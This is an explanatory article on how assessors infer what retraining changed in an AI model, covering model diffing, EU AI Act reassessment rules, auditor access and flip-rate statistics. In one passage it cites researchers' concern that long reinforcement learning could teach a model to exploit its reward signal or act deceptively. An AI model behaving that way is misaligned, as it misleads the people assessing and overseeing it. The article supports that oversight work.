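# Reverse-engineering a retrained AI model to find out what changed, and how far an assessment can rely on it

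## What retraining does to a model, and why assessors work backwards

Reverse-engineering a retrained AI model means inferring from the finished model what further training changed in it, without relying on the records of that training. The people with reason to do this are assessors, meaning anyone inside or outside the company that developed the model who must judge whether it meets stated requirements, for instance that a lending system treats applicants fairly. Retraining is any later round of training that alters an existing model. It includes fine-tuning, which uses a comparatively small dataset to add or adjust a behaviour, and the training of systems that keep learning while people use them. Each round may also change the model's behaviour in ways that nobody asked for.

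Developers train models rather than write them like ordinary software, so assessors can't find those differences just by reading the model.

### Numbers that nobody wrote

A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI systems, is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. It takes a row of numbers as input, multiplies and adds through a series of layers, and outputs a set of scores. Engineers write the code that fixes the order of these operations. The multipliers, called weights, come from training.

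Training usually starts from random weights. The computer runs some examples through the network, compares the output with the wanted one and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. It then calculates, for every weight, how the loss would respond if that weight alone rose slightly, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the rule for a weight w is

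w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is its sensitivity to that weight, and η is a small step size that the engineers choose. Then the next examples follow. A language model goes through this cycle on text, predicting each time the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, goes through it on labelled cases such as scans with a diagnosis attached. Retraining repeats the procedure on new examples and starts from the old model's weights.

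Nobody in this process states what the network should learn from the examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

A model's weights stay the same for every input, while its activations, the intermediate numbers its layers produce, vary with the input. The final scores are called logits. A language model produces one for each token that could come next, and a classifier produces one for each category. To turn logits into probabilities, the computer raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. Three possible answers with logits of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If retraining raises the last logit from 0 to 2 and leaves the others alone, the probabilities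 become about 42, 16 and 42 per cent. The first two answers are now less likely, although their logits are unchanged. A difference in an answer's probability between two versions of a model therefore doesn't show that the answer's own logit changed.

Researchers look for meaning in a model's activations. A layer with a thousand activations can be pictured as a space with a thousand dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space (a fixed pattern across many activations) that appears to stand for one recognisable concept. Researchers find features with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a very long list. They have extracted millions of features from language models this way, according to *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025).

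Some neurons, the individual units of a network, stand for one concept, but many respond to several unrelated things. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk to fellow researchers, Chris Olah offers superposition as an explanation. A network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it packs them in at angles to one another. This works because most features are absent from most inputs and rarely interfere with one another. In one toy network, five features fitted into two dimensions. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, counts Olah among the first to try to work out systematically what happens inside neural networks. Even so, Olah says in the talk that he has no compelling definition of a feature. His best attempt is something like a fundamental unit of the network's computation, and he does not know how to make that precise.

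### Why nobody can read a weight update

With ordinary software, programmers write source code and a compiler turns it into a binary file that the machine runs. Olah compares a network's weights to the binary, its activations to the state of the running program, and its features to the program's variables. Nothing corresponds to the source code, because training produces the weights directly from an objective.

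When software developers issue an update, they can print a "diff", a list of the lines removed and added. A reviewer who knows the program reads perhaps ten lines and asks what each is for. An assessor with both versions of a neural network can also subtract one set of weights from the other. The result is exact but useless to read, because it is a list of entries such as "0.0132 became 0.0129", with no names or comments, and may be as long as the model itself. Each training step calculates a correction for every weight the developers have not frozen, so a dataset of a few hundred examples may change millions of weights.

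A weight is informative only once somebody knows what it connects. In one of Olah's examples from image-recognition networks, a unit that responds to cars draws on units that respond to windows in the upper part of the picture and to wheels in the lower part. The weights between these units make obvious sense, but only because somebody had first worked out which units respond to windows and wheels. Nobody has done that for a great many of the units in a network.

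### What assessors say about it

Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025) interviewed experts about how changes in AI systems affect assessment for *AI Impermanence*, a study published in the journal IEEE Access. Between August and November 2022 they held 25 interviews with 26 experts: 14 technical specialists from industry, such as data scientists and machine-learning engineers, eight academic researchers and four assessors. They analysed the 257 pages of transcript with techniques from grounded theory, an approach in which researchers build their categories from the material instead of testing a hypothesis. They labelled 529 passages on how systems change and merged the labels into 14 broader categories. Then they looked for causes and consequences, and derived eight implications for assessment.

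The study distinguishes change by accident, change by update and change by design. Accidental change may start with a hidden flaw in the data, a swapped camera or a shift in the outside world. The grocery service Instacart used a model to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products, and the model's accuracy fell from 93 to 61 per cent in March 2020 because the pandemic had abruptly changed what people bought. Change by update comes from retraining or newly added data. Change by design happens in systems that keep learning during operation. One interviewee, a doctoral researcher, imagined an image-recognition system that keeps learning to identify new employees in a mostly white society and gradually becomes better at recognising white people than people of colour. Bena, one of the paper's authors, labels the three kinds "unintended", "occasional" and "certain" in a table in *New Paper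 Accepted*, the paper's announcement.

This distinction affects what an assessor can find, a point the study does not dwell on. Updates and continuous learning produce a new set of weights, which an assessor can examine. The change in shoppers' habits could spoil the predictions without any change to the weights, so comparing model versions would not have explained it.

Some of the eight implications are more about when and where a certificate remains valid than about finding what changed. For example, rare cases may surface long after a test, and a proof of conformity earned in one region may not carry over to another. Others directly concern the difficulty of assessing a retrained system. Brecker and colleagues write that with complex learning systems, "assessors often have no other means than to backward reengineer the system" if they want to determine what changed and what the consequences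 are.

Their first reason is that nobody can foresee which data will alter the decision logic. Even experts find it hard to tell whether a new batch of data will change a system slightly or substantially, and an aspect of the data that looks important to an assessor may have little effect. This is unsurprising, because the correction training makes to any one weight depends on the current values of the others. The interviewees had seen organisations retrain systems to extend them to a new region or task. They said the extension frequently failed and the organisation had to go back to the earlier model.

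Assessors also have to tell wanted changes from unwanted ones. Organisations retrain a system because they want it to change, so finding a change does not show that something went wrong. Developers may check new data for bias by hand and still end up with a less accurate system, or one at risk of "becoming biased along the journey", as a senior data scientist put it. The outputs do not always reveal the fault. Brecker and colleagues describe a system that has learned to rely on lighting conditions as a predictor. Such a system may well keep giving correct answers while the lighting stays the same, so an assessor who sees only the answers has no reason to suspect a fault.

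The interviewees knew of some tools that might fill the gap, mostly from the branch of engineering that keeps deployed models running. They found these tools so expensive that some uses of AI would no longer be worth the money. Most covered only part of the problem, such as spotting input data that departs from the usual pattern, and people had to set them up in advance and run them. For an assessor, the worst shortcoming is that the tools detected a deviation in behaviour only after it had occurred. They could limit further damage, but they offered no assurance about a model that had just been retrained.

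The interviewees also did not think it safe to reassess only the part of the system that seems affected. They said the whole system very often needs another assessment after each round of learning, and in a system that learns continuously, the next round may begin before anyone has finished studying the last. Many organisations had therefore avoided retraining altogether, or preferred rule-based and other explainable systems in which a person can see what has been learnt. Brecker and colleagues mention reverse-engineering only as a fallback for when nothing better exists. They do not recommend it, and they call for research that would make it unnecessary.

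The study records what experts believe and remember. Nobody in it reverse-engineers anything, so it offers no evidence on how often the attempt succeeds or how long it takes. The sentence about having no other means is the paper's own wording, with no supporting quotation or count of the interviewees who held that view. Only four interviewees are assessors, so most of the testimony about assessors' difficulties comes from other people, and most of the interviewees live in Europe. The paper also makes a small reporting error, giving a total interview time of 901 minutes when interviews averaging 46 minutes should add up to about 1,150. The error doesn't damage the argument, but it is another reason to treat the study as a careful collection of professional opinion and not to draw frequencies from it.

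The age of the interviews matters more. They ended in November 2022, and most methods for comparing two versions of a model are newer than that, so what the interviewees said about tools is out of date. "No other means" is also a little too strong, because an assessor can ask the old and new models the same questions and compare the answers without looking inside either. But somebody has to think of the questions. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that standard evaluations of language models test only the abilities and tendencies their designers had in mind, and so miss unexpected shifts between revisions. They reached this point from a different direction and several years later, which suggests that the interviewees' basic complaint still holds even though the tools have changed.

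### Studying the change instead of the model

An assessor's task depends greatly on how much of the model has to be worked out backwards, and the most ambitious approach is to work out all of it. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post by Evan Hubinger (as evhub), describes Olah's hope for a kind of reverse compilation that would turn a network into code people can understand. The code might be as large as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but it would be faithful to the network. Gabriel Goh, then a colleague of Olah's at OpenAI, suggested in the comments that "faithful" could mean in practice that the readable version can replace the original without losing accuracy.

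Daniel Filan reviewed the post about a year later. He found some of the research directions promising but left open whether anyone could understand powerful systems. The work Olah's team had published by then relied on people inspecting all the weights and neurons by hand, and he did not expect that to scale.

Model diffing aims to explain what changed between models rather than everything a model does. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), an Anthropic research note that Chris Olah co-wrote, traces the idea to 2018 and Olah's Clarity team at OpenAI. An early public mention, the 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, presents diffing as a systematic comparison of models in terms of high-level concepts, which could let an overseer follow how a model develops during training. The 2024 note compares diffing to the way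 programmers review a program by its successive changes. Lindsey and colleagues write that one might similarly hope to review a model's safety "by focusing on how it has changed from a previously deployed model".

Researchers don't fully agree on what "model diffing" covers. *Diff Mining* (2026) defines it as the study of how a model's representations and internal circuitry change during fine-tuning. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, define it as any comparison of models' internal representations, though they note that most applications so far have compared a base model with its fine-tuned version. Kempf and colleagues also include methods that describe differences in behaviour without examining the models' internals. An assessor may need both kinds of method, so the broad sense, reverse-engineering aimed only at the differences between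 two models, is more useful.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) state the premise behind all of this in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. A language model acquires its general knowledge in a first phase called pre-training, which takes a great deal of computation. Fine-tuning typically takes far less, so it should change the model only to a limited extent, and a limited change should be easier to understand than the entire model.

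Some evidence suggests that retraining changes relatively little in a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning changed models' weights very little, and other work in which it mostly adjusted existing abilities. Lindsey and colleagues got a similar impression when they compared Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. They trained a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes both models with one list of features. Of a million features, between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model, together about one per cent of the list.

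That figure is encouraging but should not be relied on. Lindsey and colleagues call their results very preliminary, and they could not readily interpret most of the features that belonged to only one model. The two models also shared a few thousand features that they represented along quite different directions. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these are old concepts that fine-tuning put to a new use, which a count of new features would miss. Minder and colleagues later found that this type of crosscoder can label a feature as new when the old model already had it. They also say there is still no conclusive evidence that fine-tuning generally repurposes abilities more than it creates them.

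The premise that retraining makes only limited changes should also weaken as retraining grows, because it assumes that fine-tuning uses much less computation than pre-training. A developer who devotes a large share of the total computation to later training has less reason to rely on it. Minder and colleagues worry in particular about long reinforcement learning, in which a model practises extended tasks for reward and could learn to exploit the reward signal or to act deceptively. An assessor would badly want a short list of changes after such training, but may be less likely to get one.

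Even when the change is small, comparing two versions of a model is harder than comparing two versions of a program. A software reviewer can judge ten changed lines because she understands, or can look up, the thousands around them. In a neural network, the unchanged part is as poorly understood as the changed part. A small change in weights can also cause a large change in behavior, just as a one-character edit can break a program. Anthropic, introducing a later project that extends diffing to models with different architectures, warns that the method is "not a silver bullet", since a single comparison can turn up thousands of features found in only one of the two models. An assessor still has to decide which of those features matter.

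## What an assessment of a change must answer, and with what access

Assessors tend to conflate four questions: whether a difference exists, what exactly changed, what caused the change, and whether it matters. Each question needs its own evidence, and an assessor may have enough access to answer only one of them.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a case in which the four diverge. A retailer buys an AI system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs, and its HR department regularly retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. The purpose and the kind of data stay the same, but the system's performance may shift slightly between demographic groups.

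### Four questions and the evidence for each

Establishing that something changed is usually the easiest part. An assessor who has both files of weights can compare their checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's entire contents. If the codes differ, so do the files. But retraining nearly always changes the file, so the assessor learns little from this about how the system treats applicants. To find that out, the assessor has to run the same applications through both versions and compare the results person by person, because totals can hide changes. Suppose each version shortlists 300 of the same 1,000 people, but 30 drop off the list and 30 others replace them. The shortlisting rate is 30 per cent both times, although 60 people got a different answer. If the system is a language model that picks its words partly at random, the assessor also needs to repeat the runs, because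 even the old model can give different answers to the same application.

Behaviour can also change while the weights stay the same. In another version of CERRE's case, the HR department only adjusts how much each criterion counts towards the ranking and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist. Companies may also add tools, rewrite the standing instructions given to a language model or replace the filters around it. An assessor who compares only the models will miss these changes.

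To say what changed, an assessor needs a description that holds for new cases. For example, the description might be "The new version ranks people with gaps in their employment lower", which the assessor can test on applications that weren't used to come up with it. If it holds, the assessor has found one change, though there may be others.

The cause of a change can mean the part of the training that produced it, such as a batch of applications from an unusual year, or the part of the network that now produces the behaviour. In either case, the convincing evidence comes from an intervention. The developer can retrain the model without the suspect applications, or a researcher can alter the suspect part of the network, and then check whether the effect disappears. Finding that the batch contained many applicants with employment gaps is a reason to retrain without it, but doesn't show that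 the batch caused the change.

Whether the change matters depends on the requirement. If the retailer must keep the gap in shortlisting rates between two groups below a stated limit, the assessor needs to measure the gap on applicants like the real ones, and a system over the limit fails whatever the cause. Sometimes the harm occurs in a different system. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of an operation and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm. An update makes the risk estimates more accurate for elderly patients, so an assessor who examined only the updated system would report an improvement. But the alarm system may then perform worse, even though nobody changed it, because its developers validated it on the old scores.

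### The European test for a modified system

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many of those for hiring, education and law enforcement. The provider, roughly the organisation that develops a system and markets it under its own name, must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, data governance, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

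Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system has gone on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the purpose covered by the assessment. Under Article 43(4), on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a substantially modified high-risk system must be reassessed even if it stays with its current user.

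The definition requires that compliance "is affected", but the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, which reproduces part of the Act's explanatory preamble, requires only that a change "may affect" compliance. The difference matters to an assessor because the strict reading requires somebody to find an effect, while on the looser one it is enough that nobody can rule one out, which is often the case after retraining. The articles carry more legal weight than the preamble, but courts and regulators use the preamble to interpret them.

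The exception for planned changes matters most for retraining. Article 43(4) spells it out for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. A provider can't list the weight changes that future data will cause, and the experts whom Brecker and colleagues interviewed doubted that anyone could foresee even their rough size. What a provider can fix beforehand is a set of limits, for example a minimum accuracy and a maximum gap between groups. CERRE interprets the exception in much this way: performance may move, provided it stays within the limits of the risk assessment. (American regulators accept a comparable advance plan for medical devices.)

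Providers can therefore influence how often retraining triggers a reassessment, because fewer later retrainings fall outside the initial assessment if it covers a wider range of changes. CERRE's paper calls this a strategic choice because it determines in advance how the burden of reassessment falls on the companies that supply and use a system. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported the paper's series or contributed to it. Companies that constantly update their products have an interest in which changes require reassessment, though CERRE attributes the paper's views to its author alone.

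The legal test depends mainly on one of the four questions, whether the change matters. It presupposes that there was a change, and it requires a description only to the extent that somebody must check the change against the provider's plan. It also has a causal element, since the effect on compliance must result from a change to the system. Instacart's fall in accuracy during the pandemic would probably not qualify, because the shoppers had changed rather than the model. But nobody has to find out which training data were responsible, and the assessor can choose how to establish any of this.

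The Blue Guide, the European Commission's general handbook on product rules, allows a provider to skip repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification didn't affect. When a manufacturer fits a new motor to a machine, an engineer can usually identify the unaffected aspects. Identifying them in a retrained network requires knowing what the retraining changed.

In June 2026 the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises the Act, was still preparing guidelines on when an update stops being routine. CERRE proposes that the criteria be new functions that raise the risk, and significant changes in performance or in properties such as bias or robustness. It also proposes listing examples of changes that are routine and changes that are not, as medical-device regulators already do. CERRE acknowledges that some case-by-case judgement would still be needed.

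The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements and the accompanying duties of providers. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields of use such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product-safety law. The regulation amended another paragraph of Article 43 but did not change the definition of substantial modification or the rule on reassessment.

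The Omnibus keeps a different test for high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin. The Act will generally apply to them only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs", although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The legislators did not say whether retraining on fresh data changes a system's design. A provider that retrains an older system in 2028 may have to settle this before considering whether the retraining is a substantial modification.

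### When a modifier becomes the provider of a general-purpose model

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models that other companies adapt to many tasks. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model may become the provider of a new one, with a provider's duties. The Act doesn't settle how much modification that takes, so the European Commission addressed it in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025).

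The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that a modifier counts as a provider only after making a "significant change" to how general or capable the model is, or to its systemic risk (the large-scale risk that comes with the most capable models). The Commission decides this case by case. It will generally presume a significant change if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. For a model trained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²³, far more than most fine-tuning uses.

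The threshold applies only to outsiders. According to Orrick's earlier note, *EU Commission* (2025), any further training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. A developer could retrain its own model using half as much computation as the original training and still legally have the same model. An outsider who crosses the threshold takes on duties only for the modification.

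Computation is easy to count but is only a rough guide to a modification's effects. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes how companies that fine-tune a model can create or amplify risks by improving its capabilities or compromising its safety features. Compromising a safety feature can take little computation, so the modification an assessor most needs to examine may fall well below the one-third threshold. The Commission could still catch it under the case-by-case test, but the company would first have to notice that the safety feature had been compromised.

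The same event can also be classified differently under the rules for models and the rules for systems. In another version of the recruitment case, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside its ranking tool with a newer version, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. If the model's original developer trained the newer version from the old one, the two count as the same model under the rules for models, but the ranking tool may still have undergone a substantial modification under the rules for systems.

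### What each level of access can show

The law fixes what somebody must establish. Whether an assessor can establish it depends largely on access.

| Access | Did anything change? | What changed? | What caused it? | Does it matter for the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Yes, on the inputs tried, if the old model still answers or somebody saved its answers | Only what the questions happen to bring out | No, though answers may suggest a cause | Yes, if the requirement concerns results and the test cases are representative |
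| Queries with logits | Yes, including shifts too small to alter the answer | As with queries, in finer detail | No | As with queries, with earlier warning of cases close to the line |
| Weights of the new model | Only with a record of the old one | What the model represents now, but not which parts are new | Which parts of the network produce a behaviour, but not where they came from | As with logits, plus a stronger search for hidden failures |
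| Weights of both models | Yes | The best basis for an answer, though never a guaranteed complete list | Which internal differences produce the new behaviour | As with the new model's weights, with the search aimed at the differences |
| Both models, training data and records | Yes | As with both models, and the assessor can also compare the result with what the developer intended | Yes, if somebody can afford to retrain without the suspect data | Yes, including whether the provider had planned the change |

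Access to logits greatly reduces the number of queries needed to detect a change. Suppose retraining lowers the probability that a model answers "reject" to one fixed question from 90 to 88 per cent. An assessor who sees only the answers needs about 3,800 from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop, at the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. With logits, one query to each version is enough. Neither kind of access reveals a change in the model's response to a question that nobody has thought to ask.

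The biggest step in the table is from the new model alone to both models, because most methods for finding out what changed need both. If the old model has been deleted, an assessor can't subtract its weights from the new model's or run fresh text through it to compare activations. A crosscoder also needs activations from both models. With the new model alone, a researcher might find a feature that represents gaps in employment and show that it lowers an applicant's rank, but she couldn't tell whether the old model had it too.

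Old models can become unavailable for ordinary reasons. A system that learns in use may overwrite its earlier state, and a vendor that serves its model online may withdraw the previous version, which its customers never held. Saved answers from the old model help a little, but they cover only the questions people asked at the time, and the suspicions worth checking tend to arise later. If the starting point was an openly published model, the assessor can download it again. A developer with complete records could also repeat the original training, at the original cost, but would probably get a similar model rather than an exact copy.

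Without the old model, an assessor can still check whether the new one meets its requirement, since a limit on unequal treatment applies to the new version by itself. The assessor can also still apply the legal test in part. CERRE describes the initial conformity assessment, which is a set of documents, as the reference point for judging later changes. If those documents record the old system's performance in detail, an assessor can check the new one against them. General-purpose systems outside the high-risk category usually have no such assessment.

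### What outside assessors get

Under European law, the provider itself assesses most high-risk systems in the listed fields of use. Article 43 prescribes an internal procedure, with no outside body, for every such field except biometrics. An internal assessor can have access to both models, the data and the records, provided the company kept them.

Independent organisations called notified bodies take part in some assessments of biometric systems and regulated products. Under Annex VII of the Act, a notified body may receive full access to the training and test data where its task requires it. It can access the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient, and subject to the law on trade secrets. Anyone trying to reverse-engineer a change would want access to the model before the data, because the search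 begins with the weights.

The Omnibus is more specific about access in two situations. When another company substantially modifies a high-risk system and so becomes its provider, the original provider must hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing and validation, where relevant. The Omnibus also gives the AI Office powers over the systems it supervises, chiefly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office may order companies to open their systems to inspection, explain them, and retain data and documents. It may also appoint independent experts and auditors. If the Office treats weights as data, a retention order could preserve an old model, but only if it arrives before the weights are deleted.

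Beyond these powers, outside assessors largely depend on what developers offer. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI companies take in embedded third-party evaluators, and Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, pledged that his company would match the commitment. The promises are voluntary. An embedded evaluator could in principle see everything an internal assessor sees, but working inside the company does not by itself give her access to the weights. To study a retrained model, she would also need the previous version and the training records.

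Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that audits of leading systems had relied mainly on queries, which were not enough. An assessor who has the weights can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a forbidden answer, instead of guessing. She can also study the model's internal workings, or fine-tune it to see which hidden abilities a little training brings out. Documents, data and the developer's test results help her decide where to look.

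The argument is strongest for unexpected changes. In Brecker's example, a system that relies on lighting conditions answers correctly until the lighting changes. The argument is weaker where the requirement concerns a measurable result. For example, an assessor who can submit a representative set of applications to the ranking tool may be able to establish a gap in shortlisting rates without examining the model's internals.

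Developers' main objections concern security and trade secrets. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. Competitors would most like to see the training data and methods. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal protections against these risks. For example, an assessor might run analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or work on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement.

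Security is a good reason not to send copies of a model to outsiders, but a much weaker reason to refuse supervised work on the developer's own machines, which is roughly what an embedded evaluator would do. The difficulty with such work is independence, because the developer controls the machines and could restrict what the assessor computes or supply a model that differs from the one in public use. Casper and colleagues also want assessors to disclose what access they had, since "we found no problem" means less from an assessor who could only ask the model questions.

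## Measuring whether behaviour has changed

The simplest result of a case-by-case comparison is the share of cases where the original and retrained models give different outputs, which engineers call churn. An assessor can calculate churn without knowing the correct answers, so they can do it on last month's job applications before anybody knows who would have been a good hire.

If the assessor does have correct answers, she can sort the differences by direction. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the negative-flip rate, the number of negative flips divided by the number of test cases. Its example is a photo manager whose "new and improved" version mislabels pictures that the old version labelled correctly. *Multimodal Abstention That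 Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) also uses the rate, and cites work that applies it to new versions of language models and to preference alignment, which trains a model to give the kind of answer people prefer.

### A better average with 300 new errors

Suppose a hospital retrains a classifier that sorts scans into "refer" and "don't refer", and tests both versions on the same 10,000 scans. Accuracy rises from 92.0 to 92.5 per cent. The paired results look like this:

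| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 8,900 | 300 | 9,200 |
| Old model wrong | 350 | 450 | 800 |
| Total | 9,250 | 750 | 10,000 |

The negative-flip rate is 300 / 10,000, or 3.0 per cent. Churn is 650 / 10,000, or 6.5 per cent, thirteen times the change in accuracy. Churn could be higher with more than two categories, because the models might give different wrong answers to some of the 450 scans both got wrong. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) proposes another ratio, the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips. Here it is 300 / 750, so two in five of the mistakes doctors will now see are ones the old version didn't make.

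To check whether the rise in accuracy could be luck, a statistician would use McNemar's test, which ignores the 9,350 scans where nothing flipped. If the two versions were equally accurate, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like 650 tosses of a fair coin. The test compares the imbalance with what such tosses would produce:

χ² = (350 − 300)² / (350 + 300) = 2,500 / 650 ≈ 3.85

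The usual 5 per cent threshold is 3.84, so the improvement only just passes. With 349 positive flips instead of 350, the statistic would be 3.70 and the improvement would not be significant. A common correction for small samples also takes the original result below the threshold, to 3.69. Still, pairing the cases made the test much more sensitive. If the hospital had tested each version on its own set of 10,000 scans, chance alone would have produced a gap of half a point or more about one time in five.

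McNemar's test is easy to misread because it tests for a change in accuracy, not in behaviour. If 3,000 scans had flipped from right to wrong and 3,000 from wrong to right, the statistic would be zero. For a classifier that always gives the same output for the same input, a single flip proves that the behaviour has changed.

The flips may also cluster. Suppose 1,000 of the scans come from an older machine, and they include 200 of the negative flips but only 50 of the positive ones. Accuracy on that machine's scans has then dropped by 15 percentage points, while accuracy on the other 9,000 has risen by about 2.2, and overall accuracy is still up half a point. An assessor needs the paired list, not just the two overall percentages, to sort the flips by machine, age group or hospital. She should confirm any pattern on fresh scans, because sorting 650 flips in enough ways will turn up a group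 that looks bad by chance.

### Flip rates in published updates

Yan and colleagues measured flips on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) studied what happens to a company's own application when its underlying language model changes. For each version of the underlying model, they trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights for one task, using the same procedure and task data. They then compared the two adapted models question by question. The tasks included HellaSwag and PIQA, which are multiple-choice tests of everyday understanding, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

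| Update | Test | Accuracy, old to new (%) | Negative flips (% of all cases) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many training images | ImageNet | 71.4 to 76.4 | 3.98 | Yan and colleagues |
| 500 new categories added to 500 old ones | ImageNet, old categories | 80.7 to 76.4 | 8.05 | Yan and colleagues |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | HellaSwag | 72.7 to 72.9 | 10.27 | Echterhoff and colleagues |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | PIQA | 74.9 to 74.8 | 11.59 | Echterhoff and colleagues |
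| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | GSM8K | 24.5 to 33.1 | 8.49 | Echterhoff and colleagues |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | HellaSwag | 69.8 to 78.0 | 3.09 | Echterhoff and colleagues |

(The 3.98 may be a misprint. A second figure in the same row, which adjusts the flip rate for the models' accuracy, implies about 3.3.)

The Llama results on HellaSwag follow the same pattern as the hospital example, on a larger scale. Accuracy rose by less than a fifth of a percentage point, yet more than 20 per cent of the questions went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The new version was clearly better on the mathematics problems, but it still failed about a third of those the old version had solved. Echterhoff and colleagues found more negative flips where the two versions were closer in accuracy. This is partly arithmetic, because the new version can't have more negative flips than errors. Even so, an assessor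 shouldn't approve an update just because its average accuracy barely changed.

Llama 2 was a new model that Meta trained on more data, so these figures reflect a bigger change than most retraining involves. But negative flips also remained when Yan and colleagues continued training the old model on the enlarged data. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) describes the same problem in models that developers fine-tune again whenever they collect more data.

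Flips are harder to define when the output is free text. Two versions of a chatbot will seldom produce the same paragraph, so churn is close to 100 per cent unless the assessor decides which differences count, for instance whether the model refused or what final figure it gave. Echterhoff and colleagues scored summaries of conversations by how many words they shared with a person's summary, and counted any fall in the score as a negative flip. By that standard, 49 per cent of the summaries got worse between Llama 1 and Llama 2. Two equally good models that worded things differently would be expected to give about the same result, so for such tasks the size of the falls is more informative than their number.

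Echterhoff and colleagues also argue for counting cases where both versions are wrong but in different ways. Users learn a model's mistakes and work around them, so replacing a familiar mistake with a new one can cause them problems even though accuracy stays the same.

### The noise floor

McNemar's test accounts for chance in the choice of test cases but not for chance in the training, which can have a larger effect. Training usually involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, and a number called the seed determines them. Repeating the training with another seed produces a different model, even with the same data.

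Yan and colleagues compared two large image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3 per cent accurate on ImageNet, but they differed on 10.4 per cent of the pictures. If half of these were negative flips, the negative-flip rate would be 5.2 per cent. They also trained a smaller network twice and counted the flips directly. The error rates were 30.24 and 30.29 per cent, and 6.44 per cent of the pictures were negative flips. The rate was 7.77 per cent for two models pre-trained on ImageNet that they fine-tuned on photographs of plants and animals. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) reports negative flips in text classifiers too, even after the slightest changes to the training process.

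So the smaller network flipped more pictures with unchanged data than a larger one did when its training data doubled. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the networks differ in size and the extra data improved accuracy. But an assessor who saw only the 3.98 per cent might well have attributed all of it to the new images.

To find the floor for a particular system, the developer has to train control models. If the update consisted of further training on this year's applications, each control starts from the same old weights and gets the same amount of training on data of the old kind, with a different seed each time. The assessor then counts each control's flips against the old model. If five controls produce between 270 and 320 negative flips, the hospital's 300 are not unusual, but if they produce between 80 and 110, something in the new data probably did matter. For a formal test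 at the 5 per cent level she would want 19 controls, because if the new data made no difference, the update would have a 1 in 20 chance of having more flips than any of them. She should also work out the floor separately for any group she is worried about, because a drop of 15 points on one machine's scans could stand out clearly even when the total doesn't.

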